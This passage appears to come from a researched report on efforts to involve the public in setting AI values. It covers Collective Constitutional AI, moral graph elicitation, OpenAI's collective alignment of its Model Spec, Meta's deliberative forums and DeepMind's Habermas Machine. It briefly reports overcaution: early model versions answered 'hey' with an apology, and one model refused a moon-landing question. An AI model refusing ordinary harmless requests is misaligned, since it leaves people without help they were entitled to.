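People without internet access are most clearly left out, since PRISM, STELA, the Global Dialogues and Community Alignment all took place online. Community Alignment's design also excluded people who don't use AI, though 16% of PRISM's participants had never knowingly used a language model. Someone who doesn't use AI may still be affected by it, for example as the tenant with the bad lease or as one of the hospital's applicants.

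Speakers of less-used languages are hard to reach even for researchers who look for them. *NusaX* (2022), a dataset in ten local languages of Indonesia, searched for annotators through local networks and campus forums. It needed two for each language and had to leave out languages for which it couldn't find them. Internet access varies greatly across the country, and travelling between islands to hold workshops would have cost too much. Some of the annotators worked on their phones because they had no laptop.

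Recruiting participants online can leave women underrepresented in some countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) collected chat histories from paid online workers in four countries, and about three-quarters of the participants in India and Pakistan were men, whereas most in Brazil were women. All of them came from one crowdwork website, so these figures show whom a researcher is likely to recruit through that site, not who uses ChatGPT in those countries.

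Data workers are missing less obviously, because many of the participants in these exercises are data workers. The researchers ask them which reply they prefer, as they would ask any member of the public. But data workers have their own interests in how companies build AI, such as their pay and how much disturbing text they have to read, and they can't raise these by choosing between replies. Kirk and colleagues concede that such participation "remains thin", since the people who give feedback rarely share in the profits.

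Children are absent too. PRISM and *Cultural Perspectives* admitted only adults, and the age groups in Community Alignment start at 18. A fifteen-year-old who uses an AI tutor could answer most of the survey questions, so the organisers chose to exclude her, whereas some other affected parties cannot take part at all.

### What changes when different people answer

Kirk and colleagues measured how much the choice of participants matters. They drew many small panels at random from the PRISM data and treated the model that each panel's members had rated highest on average, out of 21, as the panel's choice for everybody. They then checked how well the chosen models suited other people.

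Panels of ten were more likely to pick a poor model than panels of 100. In the American data, panels of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed panels of the same size, and choosing from one group generally made people outside it worse off. Surprisingly, panels of 100 white people chose models that suited the American sample slightly better on average than those chosen by representative panels, although they suited non-white people worse. Harsanyi's chooser would therefore prefer the all-white panel, but someone who used maximin probably would not. No panel could have pleased everyone, because even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among the models on the screen.

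The topics of conversation also depended on who took part. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, and older people asked more about elections. A developer who consulted only Americans would hear a lot about abortion and might never hear about problems that matter more elsewhere.

These experiments are about choosing between finished models, and people may like a model for its formatting as much as for its values. STELA is closer to choosing values. Bergman and colleagues sorted their 38 rules into ten categories and did the same with the rules developers had written for Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2.

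| Share of each set of rules | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Avoiding harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Respecting rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

The participants gave reasons a developer might not have thought of. In one sample conversation, a chatbot told a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia that he no longer qualified for a scholarship. A participant worried that such an answer could put someone off applying to university at all.

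The participants' backgrounds may not explain the differences in the table. Bergman and colleagues ran no focus groups with other Americans, who might also have asked for impartiality. They also chose ambiguous conversations and avoided very toxic ones, which gave participants less reason to ask for rules against obvious harm. The percentages are based on the number of rules, so a developer who splits one prohibition into five will seem to care about it more.

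A varied group of participants is also not enough if the options are all alike. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people, in samples representative of the same five countries. For each prompt, participants chose among four replies, three of which differed in their values. Someone who wrote "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, might want comfort that appeals to faith or comfort that does not. Preferences varied widely within every country. The 21 language models the researchers tested nearly always gave secular replies in English that stressed individual freedom, and these suited only 41% of the participants.

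Most preference data come from asking people to compare replies written by AI models. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that favoured tradition, or none that put security first. A religious annotator who sees four secular replies can only pick the one she dislikes least, and the developer will record it as her preference. When Zhang and colleagues told a model to write four replies with diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional option rose from 15% to 60%.

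## Asking the public to write or choose principles

A religious annotator who sees only secular replies could tell a developer more by writing a rule herself than by choosing between them. Researchers have asked the public for principles, reasons, preferences between replies, and values, meaning what people look to when they make choices that matter to them. Someone then has to turn the answers into text that can steer a model, and what they must add depends on the kind of answer.

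One example is a chatbot that has to tell a patient about a bad scan. Maria, who nursed her father through cancer, thinks it should find out how much the patient wants to know before it gives any survival figures.

| Researchers ask for | Maria's answer | What somebody else must work out |
|---|---|---|
| A preference | She ranks one of four replies first | Whether she liked its question, its tone or its length |
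| A principle | "The AI should be considerate" | What being considerate requires when a scan is bad |
| A reason | "It asked before giving the figures" | Whether the reason applies to other conversations |
| A value | What she paid attention to when she broke bad news to her father | Whether people without her experience should go by it |

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting rules. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says the partners chose written principles because such principles offer a direct way to steer a model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) write that they believe the model was the first language model fine-tuned on principles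 collected from the public.

The 1,002 participants were meant to represent American adults by age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not allow it. They admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months, because people in unfiltered pilots were confused and wrote off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues thought this filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it, so the filter probably removed more people than that figure suggests.

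Participants used Polis, an open-source website where people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and add their own statements after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 examples to start with, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements, removing duplicates, insults, nonsense and anything it considered irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. It removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to report anything. A model that can send email could report illegal activity, so a moderator today might keep the statement and let people vote on it.

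Next, the researchers ranked the statements by their support in both of the opinion groups that Polis had found among the voters. They kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 95 different ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, although this ranking also required support from the smaller group. The statements they left out included one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare, because neither had enough support in both groups. Huang and colleagues also set no priorities among the principles they included, and left the model to deal with any conflicts.

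Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them. The training method compares two replies, so it needs instructions such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". In an example from Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), three statements against racism and sexism became a single instruction to choose the response that "least encourages racism or sexism" and least commits related faults. Because this instruction compares replies instead of prohibiting racism, the training method still favors the less racist reply when both are racist.

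Merging duplicate statements also removed any record of how many people had asked for the same thing. Anthropic says keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it is not sure it made the right choice.

One of the three merged statements, "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", was among the researchers' own 21 examples. The researchers thought their examples had made little difference, since mostly the earliest voters would have seen them, but at least one example went into the public's constitution.

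### What the public's rules changed

The two constitutions shared roughly half of their ideas. The public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid. To test whether these differences mattered, Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

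| Test | Model with the public's constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The bias test asks questions that the model doesn't have enough information to answer, and checks whether it relies on stereotypes instead. The public's model did so less often, especially on questions about disability and physical appearance.

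The two ratings come from people who compared the models' replies. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic reported in 2023 that the models did not differ significantly on either rating. Huang and colleagues later described the difference in harmlessness as only just significant.

Neither constitution made the model noticeably more left-wing or right-wing than the other. Both models' answers to opinion polls were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public's model matched people in every political group two to three points less well than the other model did, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Although the participants were meant to represent Americans, the weaker match isn't necessarily a failure, because they had asked for an impartial model, not one that shared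 their politics.

The public's model answered factual questions more readily. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

These differences suggest that changing a constitution changes a model, but not that the model obeys it. Huang and colleagues did not measure obedience directly, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely a model follows any specific principle in its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it calls a likely mistake. A principle can have little effect if none of the prompts raises its subject.

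Some important decisions appeared in neither constitution, so a citizen who read only those documents would not have known about them. Early versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by reducing the weight that training gave to harmlessness.

### Values cards and moral graphs

OpenAI also began funding experiments of this kind through a grant programme in 2023. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the aim as finding "innovative democratic processes to govern AI behavior". The company later formed a Collective Alignment team, which OODA Loop described as an outgrowth of the programme. One of the funded projects came from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that first reported its results in *OpenAI x DFT*.

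Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the fullest account of the project in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They think public constitutions are too vague, and cite statements from the Anthropic exercise such as "The AI should be fun". Another of their examples, "The AI should not give advice", is almost identical to a statement that Anthropic lists as rejected for lack of support. The complaint is still a good one, because a principle that was included, "Choose the response that is most friendly", would not help much in answering someone with a bad scan result.

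*Moral graph elicitation* starts with a difficult request to a chatbot. In one example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. Each participant discusses the request with a second chatbot, which interviews them. If the participant offers a slogan such as "Abortion is Murder", the interviewer asks about an important choice the participant has made and what they paid attention to when making it.

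The interviewer turns a participant's answers into a *values card*, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The list leaves out anything that was merely useful. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but she values a place where they can talk intimately. The cards also separate values that share a name. Klingefjord and colleagues give three cards for honesty: one about admitting the limits of the evidence, one about preventing misunderstandings, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

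Participants then see pairs of cards and judge which is wiser for the request. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. Suppose one card is about giving patients all the facts, and Maria's is about finding out what a patient is ready to hear. A participant might judge Maria's wiser because it keeps what mattered about telling the truth and balances that with the patient's feelings. The judgements form a *moral graph*, a network in which each arrow runs from one card to another that participants judged wiser for a particular situation.

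Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 people in the United States, using three divisive requests. About 89% of the participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. Cards from people with relevant experience, including some from women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had to decide beforehand who the experts were.

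These figures are impressive for such a divisive subject, but the method may produce them partly by changing the question. Someone who says that abortion is murder makes a claim about what a foetus is owed, but one of the cards was about helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. The participant may sincerely value that, but it isn't what she came to say, and hardly anybody would object to it.

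Klingefjord and colleagues see removing ideological statements as a benefit. It may well be one when a chatbot only has to talk to the girl considering an abortion, since she can hear good advice from people who disagree about abortion. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a hospital's AI system should schedule the operation. The researchers accept that their approach is not best suited to conflicts in which one side must lose. They also left training a model for later work, so the trial did not show how a chatbot trained to follow a moral graph would behave.

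Konya et al. (2024), in *Chain of Alignment*, deal with vagueness by dividing the work between the public and experts. Members of the public agree on objectives, and mental health experts write detailed rules for achieving them. The process reliably produced objectives that at least 96% (±2 points) of the American public supported. A system that scored replies by the experts' rules agreed closely with human experts (correlation 0.84). The arrangement is attractive where experts mostly know how to achieve the objective, but Maria might object that how to break bad news is not only a technical question.

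### From rankings to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's studies went back to asking people about particular replies. The company publishes a *Model Spec* that sets out how its models should behave, and OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) reports that early pilots with around 1,000 people informed some changes to it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger effort that followed in August 2025.

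About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person saw five to twenty prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, gave their reasons, and scored and wrote criteria for a good reply. One reply came from GPT-4o, and the researchers generated the other three to represent different realistic opinions. This gave participants a wider choice than four ordinary replies from one model would have, though the researchers still decided which opinions to include.

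The participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their views with it, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same replies according to the Spec. The participants' rankings matched the model's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

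The 80% figure does not show that the public approves of the Spec. If it counts how often a person and the model put two replies in the same order, random rankings would score 50%. OpenAI also warns that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement could therefore come from that training. Having the model rank the replies again without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

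OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new wording. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the computed rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether people's stated reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed. For one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But a researcher can't read the answers of a million people, and the automated results can change with the model that does the ranking.

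Staff then reviewed the proposals. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content but did not adopt proposals for tailored political content or erotica for adults. OpenAI explains that participants judged single conversations and did not consider wider effects, such as large-scale targeted political persuasion. Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment* reproduces one of the prompts, a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Someone ranking replies to it would probably imagine an adult reader, but OpenAI must also consider children who send the same request.

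This is a fair reason not to adopt a ranking automatically. It is also a defect in the study, because the researchers could have told participants about these risks and asked again. OpenAI accepts that better methods would give people more context and more time to deliberate.

OpenAI has since moved towards asking why people prefer one reply to another. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset that pairs contested prompts with *rubrics*, written criteria for scoring a reply. A rubric could show that Maria ranked a reply first because it asked a question, and not because it was short. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings that the researchers had not used to create them. They also revealed differences in behaviour between models in the GPT-5 family. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that the company is still investing in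 collective alignment.

### Principles from people's reasons

Unlike a rubric, which applies to one prompt, a constitution needs principles that apply to many. *Grounded Constitutional AI*, a method that Bell and colleagues proposed in 2026, is meant to produce such principles from what people have already written. It combines annotators' explanations of why they preferred a reply with people's general statements about how AI should behave, because each source leaves something out. The explanations provide useful detail about tone and clarity, but they rarely mention dangers that current models already avoid, since annotators never see replies with those problems. The general statements are more likely to mention privacy and harmful content.

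A language model first rewrites each comment as one or more general principles. Software groups similar principles, and a language model summarises the most central ones in each group. The software then chooses which summaries to keep, without a vote. It favours those that best predict people's preferences when the principles come from annotators' reasons, and those closest to the centre of the whole collection when the principles come from general statements. Bell and colleagues treat closeness to the centre as a rough substitute for consensus.

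The rewriting can change people's meaning. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a participant asked for an AI that was friendly and uplifting, did not "show me any vile or unethical responses", remembered what they liked, and was always respectful. The model turned this into three principles but left out the request for respect. It also turned the request not to be shown vile or unethical responses into a rule that AI should not provide them at all. The participant may have wanted that rule for everyone or only for their own use.

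Survey participants strongly preferred the resulting grounded constitution to one that a model had inferred from preferences without reasons, both for their own use and for governing AI widely. Bell and colleagues then trained models on the two constitutions. The models' scores on standard tests barely differed, but the one trained on the grounded constitution emphasized ethics, safety and non-discrimination more.

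The method can use far more comments than a team could read, but it makes participation less meaningful. An annotator who explained that a reply was "a little snarky" was comparing two replies and had no reason to think she was helping to write a constitution. Schuster and Kilov raised the same objection to learning policies from people's judgements about individual cases.

### Constitutions that keep the disagreement

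Most of these methods are meant to find principles that many people share, or at least typical views, while moral graph elicitation is meant to find the values that participants judge wisest. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constitution that also records lasting disagreements. The proposal is for "sovereign" models, open-source models that a country develops for its own use, and uses Denmark as an example. Citizens would continually propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of citizens and developers would decide what to do with them.

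The committee would give each provision one of three labels. A *settled* provision has no serious objection left after discussion. An *underdetermined* one deliberately leaves a question open, such as which country's law applies when a Danish model operates abroad. A *contested* provision includes a main text and at least one minority text, with a record of who supported each and why.

Beltoft and colleagues set three conditions for using the label "contested", to stop people from using it to avoid hard decisions. The disagreement must continue after people have learned the relevant facts, it must divide social groups rather than just individuals, and it must be about values. If Danish patients disagreed along religious lines about whether a health chatbot should volunteer survival figures, the disagreement could qualify. A dispute about whether the figures were accurate would not qualify,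 because it would be about facts. The same committee would write both texts, because a separate body might draft the minority's badly.

Developers would still have to decide what the chatbot does with two texts. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that it could present both views, follow the main text unless a particular service chooses the other, or pass the decision to a person. The patient with the bad scan needs an answer in any case, so the label postpones part of the problem. But a record of the minority's position makes it easier to reopen the question and to notice if one group keeps losing.

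Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation, with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens. Some citizens were "bad actors" who tried to get harmful provisions adopted or to obstruct the process with false claims of disagreement. The process counted as robust if at least 90% of adopted provisions were harmless in at least 95% of runs. It stayed robust with up to 55% bad actors when they pushed harmful provisions, and up to 80% when they only made false claims.

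This robustness depends heavily on the assumption that all the developers are honest. In the simulation, a bad committee member votes for a harmful provision 95% of the time, and an honest one does so by mistake 15% of the time. A provision needs 25 votes to pass. If half of the citizens are bad, about 12 or 13 of the 25 citizens on the committee are too, and a harmful provision gets 17 or 18 votes on average, so it usually fails. Without developers on the committee, 25 of the 50 members would be bad, and the average would rise to 27 or 28 votes, which is enough to pass.

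The simulation also gives every provision a hidden label of harmful or not harmful. Real committees have no such label, and people often disagree about a value because they disagree about whether it is harmful. The simulated committee fell behind even when everyone was honest. After 100 rounds, an average of 465 items were still waiting, and it had adopted only 77% of the harmless proposals. A country that invites its citizens to keep revising a constitution will need enough staff to review their proposals.

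### Showing people the finished text

Editors can misunderstand a contribution at any stage, and the simplest way to check is to ask the contributor. In Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on an average of about 34 separate statements each, which the researchers later merged and reworded. Most participants therefore never saw most of the ideas in the constitution, let alone the final wording. OpenAI did not check its proposed changes with participants either, and acknowledges that it may have misread their intentions. In the moral graph trial, by contrast, participants judged the fairness of the final graph.

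OpenAI notes that a proper check would ask people about both the proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour. Maria might approve the sentence "Choose the response that is most considerate" and then discover that the model hides bad news from patients who want to hear it. She could correct this if the researchers showed her the sentence alongside some of the model's replies. Other people might think the same replies were right.

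## Discussion before decision: assemblies and machine mediation

Maria thinks doctors should ask patients before giving them survival figures. Someone who disagrees may have a reason she has never heard, but a survey would record both answers without letting either person respond to the other. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says polling gives "only broad indicators" of how the public may judge different proposals. Some organisers therefore have people discuss a question before they answer it, in person, by video or through an AI system that passes arguments between them.

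### What discussion adds

Suppose Maria meets Tom, whose mother died without knowing how ill she was because she never thought to ask. A cancer specialist tells them that published survival figures describe patients treated some years ago, so they may be too gloomy for someone diagnosed today. Maria could have read that in a leaflet, but she is less likely to have read Tom's objection that a patient who doesn't know what to ask may never find out. She also has to answer him. Telling him "I would have hated to hear the figures" explains her preference but gives him no reason to accept a rule that would apply to his family too. She might then propose that the chatbot always mention that figures exist and let the patient decide whether to hear them.

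An opinion that has survived this kind of exchange comes closer to what Scanlon and Habermas ask for than one that nobody has challenged. But Maria could also change her mind because Tom is a good talker, or because she dislikes being the only one who disagrees. According to Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, research on citizens' assemblies suggests that discussion can make opinions more alike or more polarised, and decisions better or worse.

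Public discussion has already helped to set the values of the algorithm that allocates kidneys in the United States. In the early 2000s, the system took account of patients' time on the waiting list and the years of life they could expect to gain. Critics asked whether it was unfair to old people and ignored medical urgency. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), public consultations led to a new algorithm that weighs ten factors, and doctors and patient groups praised it. The process took 20 years, which is too long for a company that releases a new model every few months.

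### A deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly

A *deliberative poll* takes days instead of years. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. A polling company surveys a representative sample and asks who would be willing to take part in a discussion.
2. The organisers invite some of the volunteers and keep others as a control group.
3. Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
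4. They discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views.
5. The experts answer the questions in front of all the participants.
6. The participants and the control group take the survey again.

The participants don't have to agree on anything. The result is a set of percentages from before and after the discussion, and the control group helps show how much they would have changed without it.

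A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller than a deliberative poll and meets for longer, often over several weekends. The organisers choose its members by stratified lottery. Members hear from experts and from people the issue affects, then discuss what they heard in small groups with facilitators. They draft, revise and vote on recommendations, then send a report to whoever convened the assembly. An assembly could therefore write Maria's new rule even if the organisers had never thought of it, whereas a deliberative poll could only measure support for rules already on its list.

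Both methods face what Fishkin calls a *trilemma*, the difficulty of including many people, counting them equally and having them think carefully all at the same time. Assemblies achieve the careful thought that referendums lack by including far fewer people.

### Meta's forum on chatbots

In October 2023 Meta held a deliberative poll with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on the principles that should guide chatbots. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* that 1,545 people took part over one weekend, with 1,108 more in the control groups. Participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met separately by video, in their own languages. The table shows the percentage in favour of four of the proposals before and after discussion.

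| A chatbot should, or users may | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Be as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
| Have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, if informed | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

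Participants in all four countries moved towards telling users more. But a rise in support doesn't always mean opponents changed their minds. German support for romantic relationships rose by 11 points while opposition stayed at about 50% and the number of people in the middle or without an opinion fell.

Some of the changes also look smaller when compared with the control groups. On a scale from 0 to 10, American support for using conversations without informing the user fell from 5.11 to 4.15. In the control group it fell from 5.14 to 4.77, so more than a third of the drop might have happened without discussion. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups' changes on 36 questions in each country, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. Discussion evidently changed some opinions, but on most questions the study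 can't distinguish its effect from no effect.

Even a significant result can be hard to interpret. The largest effect in Germany was on whether chatbots should rely mainly on sources from the user's own country. Participants' support rose by 0.48 points, while support in the control group, which held no discussions, fell by 0.53. The control group's decline therefore accounts for more than half of the measured effect. The two German groups had also differed significantly on 13 proposals before the event, perhaps because only about 40% of the Germans invited took part.

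The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" rose from 40% to 60%. It rose less among Brazilians, from 25% to 33%. Chang and colleagues end with lessons for technology companies, such as being open about how they use data, but do not report that Meta decided to adopt any of the proposals.

### From chatbots to agents and laws

Meta held another forum in 2024. According to Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI*, a theme of both forums was that people were open to various uses of chatbots as long as they were properly informed.

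Other companies joined in for a forum in November 2025. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft helped organise it, and 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that act for a user, for example by booking a flight. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were more open to risky tasks if the agent needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to a user's culture by asking about it, and Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they did not want agents to guess it from location or language.

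These answers are specific enough for a developer to put into a model constitution and test, for example as the rule "Ask before making a payment". But Meta describes the forum as a step towards understanding what people expect, and names no product or policy that it changed as a result. Stanford's lab has announced another forum for 2026, with more companies.

Lawmakers are another possible audience. In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which concerned algorithms that make decisions about people (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado. In December the lab helped to host a symposium on public attitudes to AI. Fifty people attended, including two members of Congress, according to the Hoover Institution.

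Local assemblies have also begun. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) lists the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California among a growing number of efforts to bring public views into AI policy. Their recommendations can affect a model's values only indirectly, for example if a legislature acts on one by requiring chatbots to identify themselves.

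### How the Habermas Machine works

Assemblies remain small because each table needs a facilitator and people can listen to only so many others. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind published the *Habermas Machine*, a system meant to remove the need for facilitators. It is a pair of language models that draft a statement a group can accept. It uses *caucus mediation*, in which a mediator hears from each person privately and then makes a proposal to everyone.

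Suppose Maria, Tom and three others must decide whether a health chatbot should volunteer survival figures. Each spends five minutes writing a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons. One model reads all five paragraphs and writes many candidate group statements. The other predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote. With three candidates, the predictions might look like this:

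| | Give the figures at once | Ask whether the patient wants them | Leave them to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom and one other | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Maria | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| The other two | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

The system then holds a simulated election. Only Maria is expected to put the middle statement first, but it would beat either of the others by three votes to two, so it wins. The voting rule also prevents several similar statements from splitting the vote.

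The five people see a few of the best candidates and rank them for themselves, and the same rule picks the winner. Each person then writes a criticism of it. One person might point out that a patient who is asked whether she wants survival figures will guess that the news is bad. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements, perhaps including one telling the chatbot to ask before the scan. They vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

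The prediction step seems to matter more than the writing. When Tessler and colleagues tested versions of the system with parts removed, the simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements. Their predictor was a version of Chinchilla, an old and fairly small model, trained on participants' own rankings. It did better than a much larger general-purpose model without that training.

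### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a generous bonus, but they were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism.

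The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated them clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The researchers measured division by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side from the percentage on the other. A group split three to two scores 20, and a group split four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, as it would if one person changed sides in a fifth of the groups split three to two. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

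Reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this change. In 75 more groups, participants rated each other's paragraphs instead of group statements, and they stayed as divided as before. But opinions also converged in the rounds that human mediators won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than the machine.

The results for minorities were mixed. In rounds where a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of its members on average. The researchers used software to estimate how much weight each statement gave to each side. The first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 29%, and the statements revised after criticism gave them 36%. But participants' own opinions shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority: the majority grew in 29% to 32% of these rounds, and the minority in 20% to 26%.

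The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, an organisation that runs citizens' assemblies, had chosen to represent the British population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. The participants heard no experts and had no stage for checking facts, so they missed one of the main benefits of a real assembly. None of the nine questions was about the values of an AI system.

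### Who gets heard

Confident and educated people may dominate any discussion. In Meta's forum, Stanford's software managed a queue of speakers, prompted people to talk if they had not volunteered, and intervened when someone was rude. Such measures can spread speaking time more evenly, but they can't make everyone equally persuasive.

If men had dominated the discussions, we might expect women's opinions to have moved towards men's, but Chang and colleagues' results show no consistent shift in that direction. In Spain, a 19-point gap over romantic relationships with chatbots narrowed to 12 points as women moved towards men. In Brazil, a 7-point gap over humanlike chatbots grew to 14 because men's support rose and women's fell. These results are weak evidence either way because they don't show who spoke or whom the others believed.

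The figures on education are more worrying. About 68% of the American participants had some higher education, and only 11 or so out of 393 had no more than primary schooling. In Spain the number was about 4 out of 414. Chang and colleagues weighted the survey results to match each country's population, but weighting can't correct the imbalance in the discussion itself. Even if one woman's survey answer counts ten times, she still gets only one person's share of the speaking time.

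People using the Habermas Machine write in private and never meet, so the loudest people can't dominate the discussion. But those who write well may have an advantage instead. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues warn that the model that predicts how participants would rank statements may make wrong predictions about people who struggle to express themselves or don't write standard English. If it wrongly predicts that a participant would accept a statement, that statement may win over one they would have preferred, and they won't have seen either. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. An AI coach could also help people put their views into words, but it could manipulate someone after building rapport with them.

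*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI would facilitate, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. This reluctance could keep many of the people with the strongest objections out of a debate about what AI systems should value, though it would matter little in a debate about prisons.

### Agreement that hides a conflict

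A statement that everyone accepts may leave out whatever they disagreed about. Maria and Tom could both accept "The chatbot should be honest and compassionate" without agreeing on when it should give the figures. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a related objection from Volpe, who argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, even Habermas did not think discussion should be organised to produce consensus.

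Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, so a group statement need not contain a single view. They also point out that revised statements gave extra weight to minorities. That result is good evidence that the system did not simply ignore dissenters in groups of five, but weaker evidence that the statements settled anything, because the measure shows where a statement lies between two sides, and a vague statement could also land in the middle. A better test would be to show Tom and Maria several chatbot replies and ask which ones their agreed statement allows. If they chose different replies, their original disagreement would remain.

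The danger probably grows with the size of the group. Tessler and colleagues accept that a system seeking the approval of thousands might produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in groups of ten, and then combining the ten results. Participants could inspect the statement at every level, so Tom could see where his objection disappeared. The team has not yet shown that this works.

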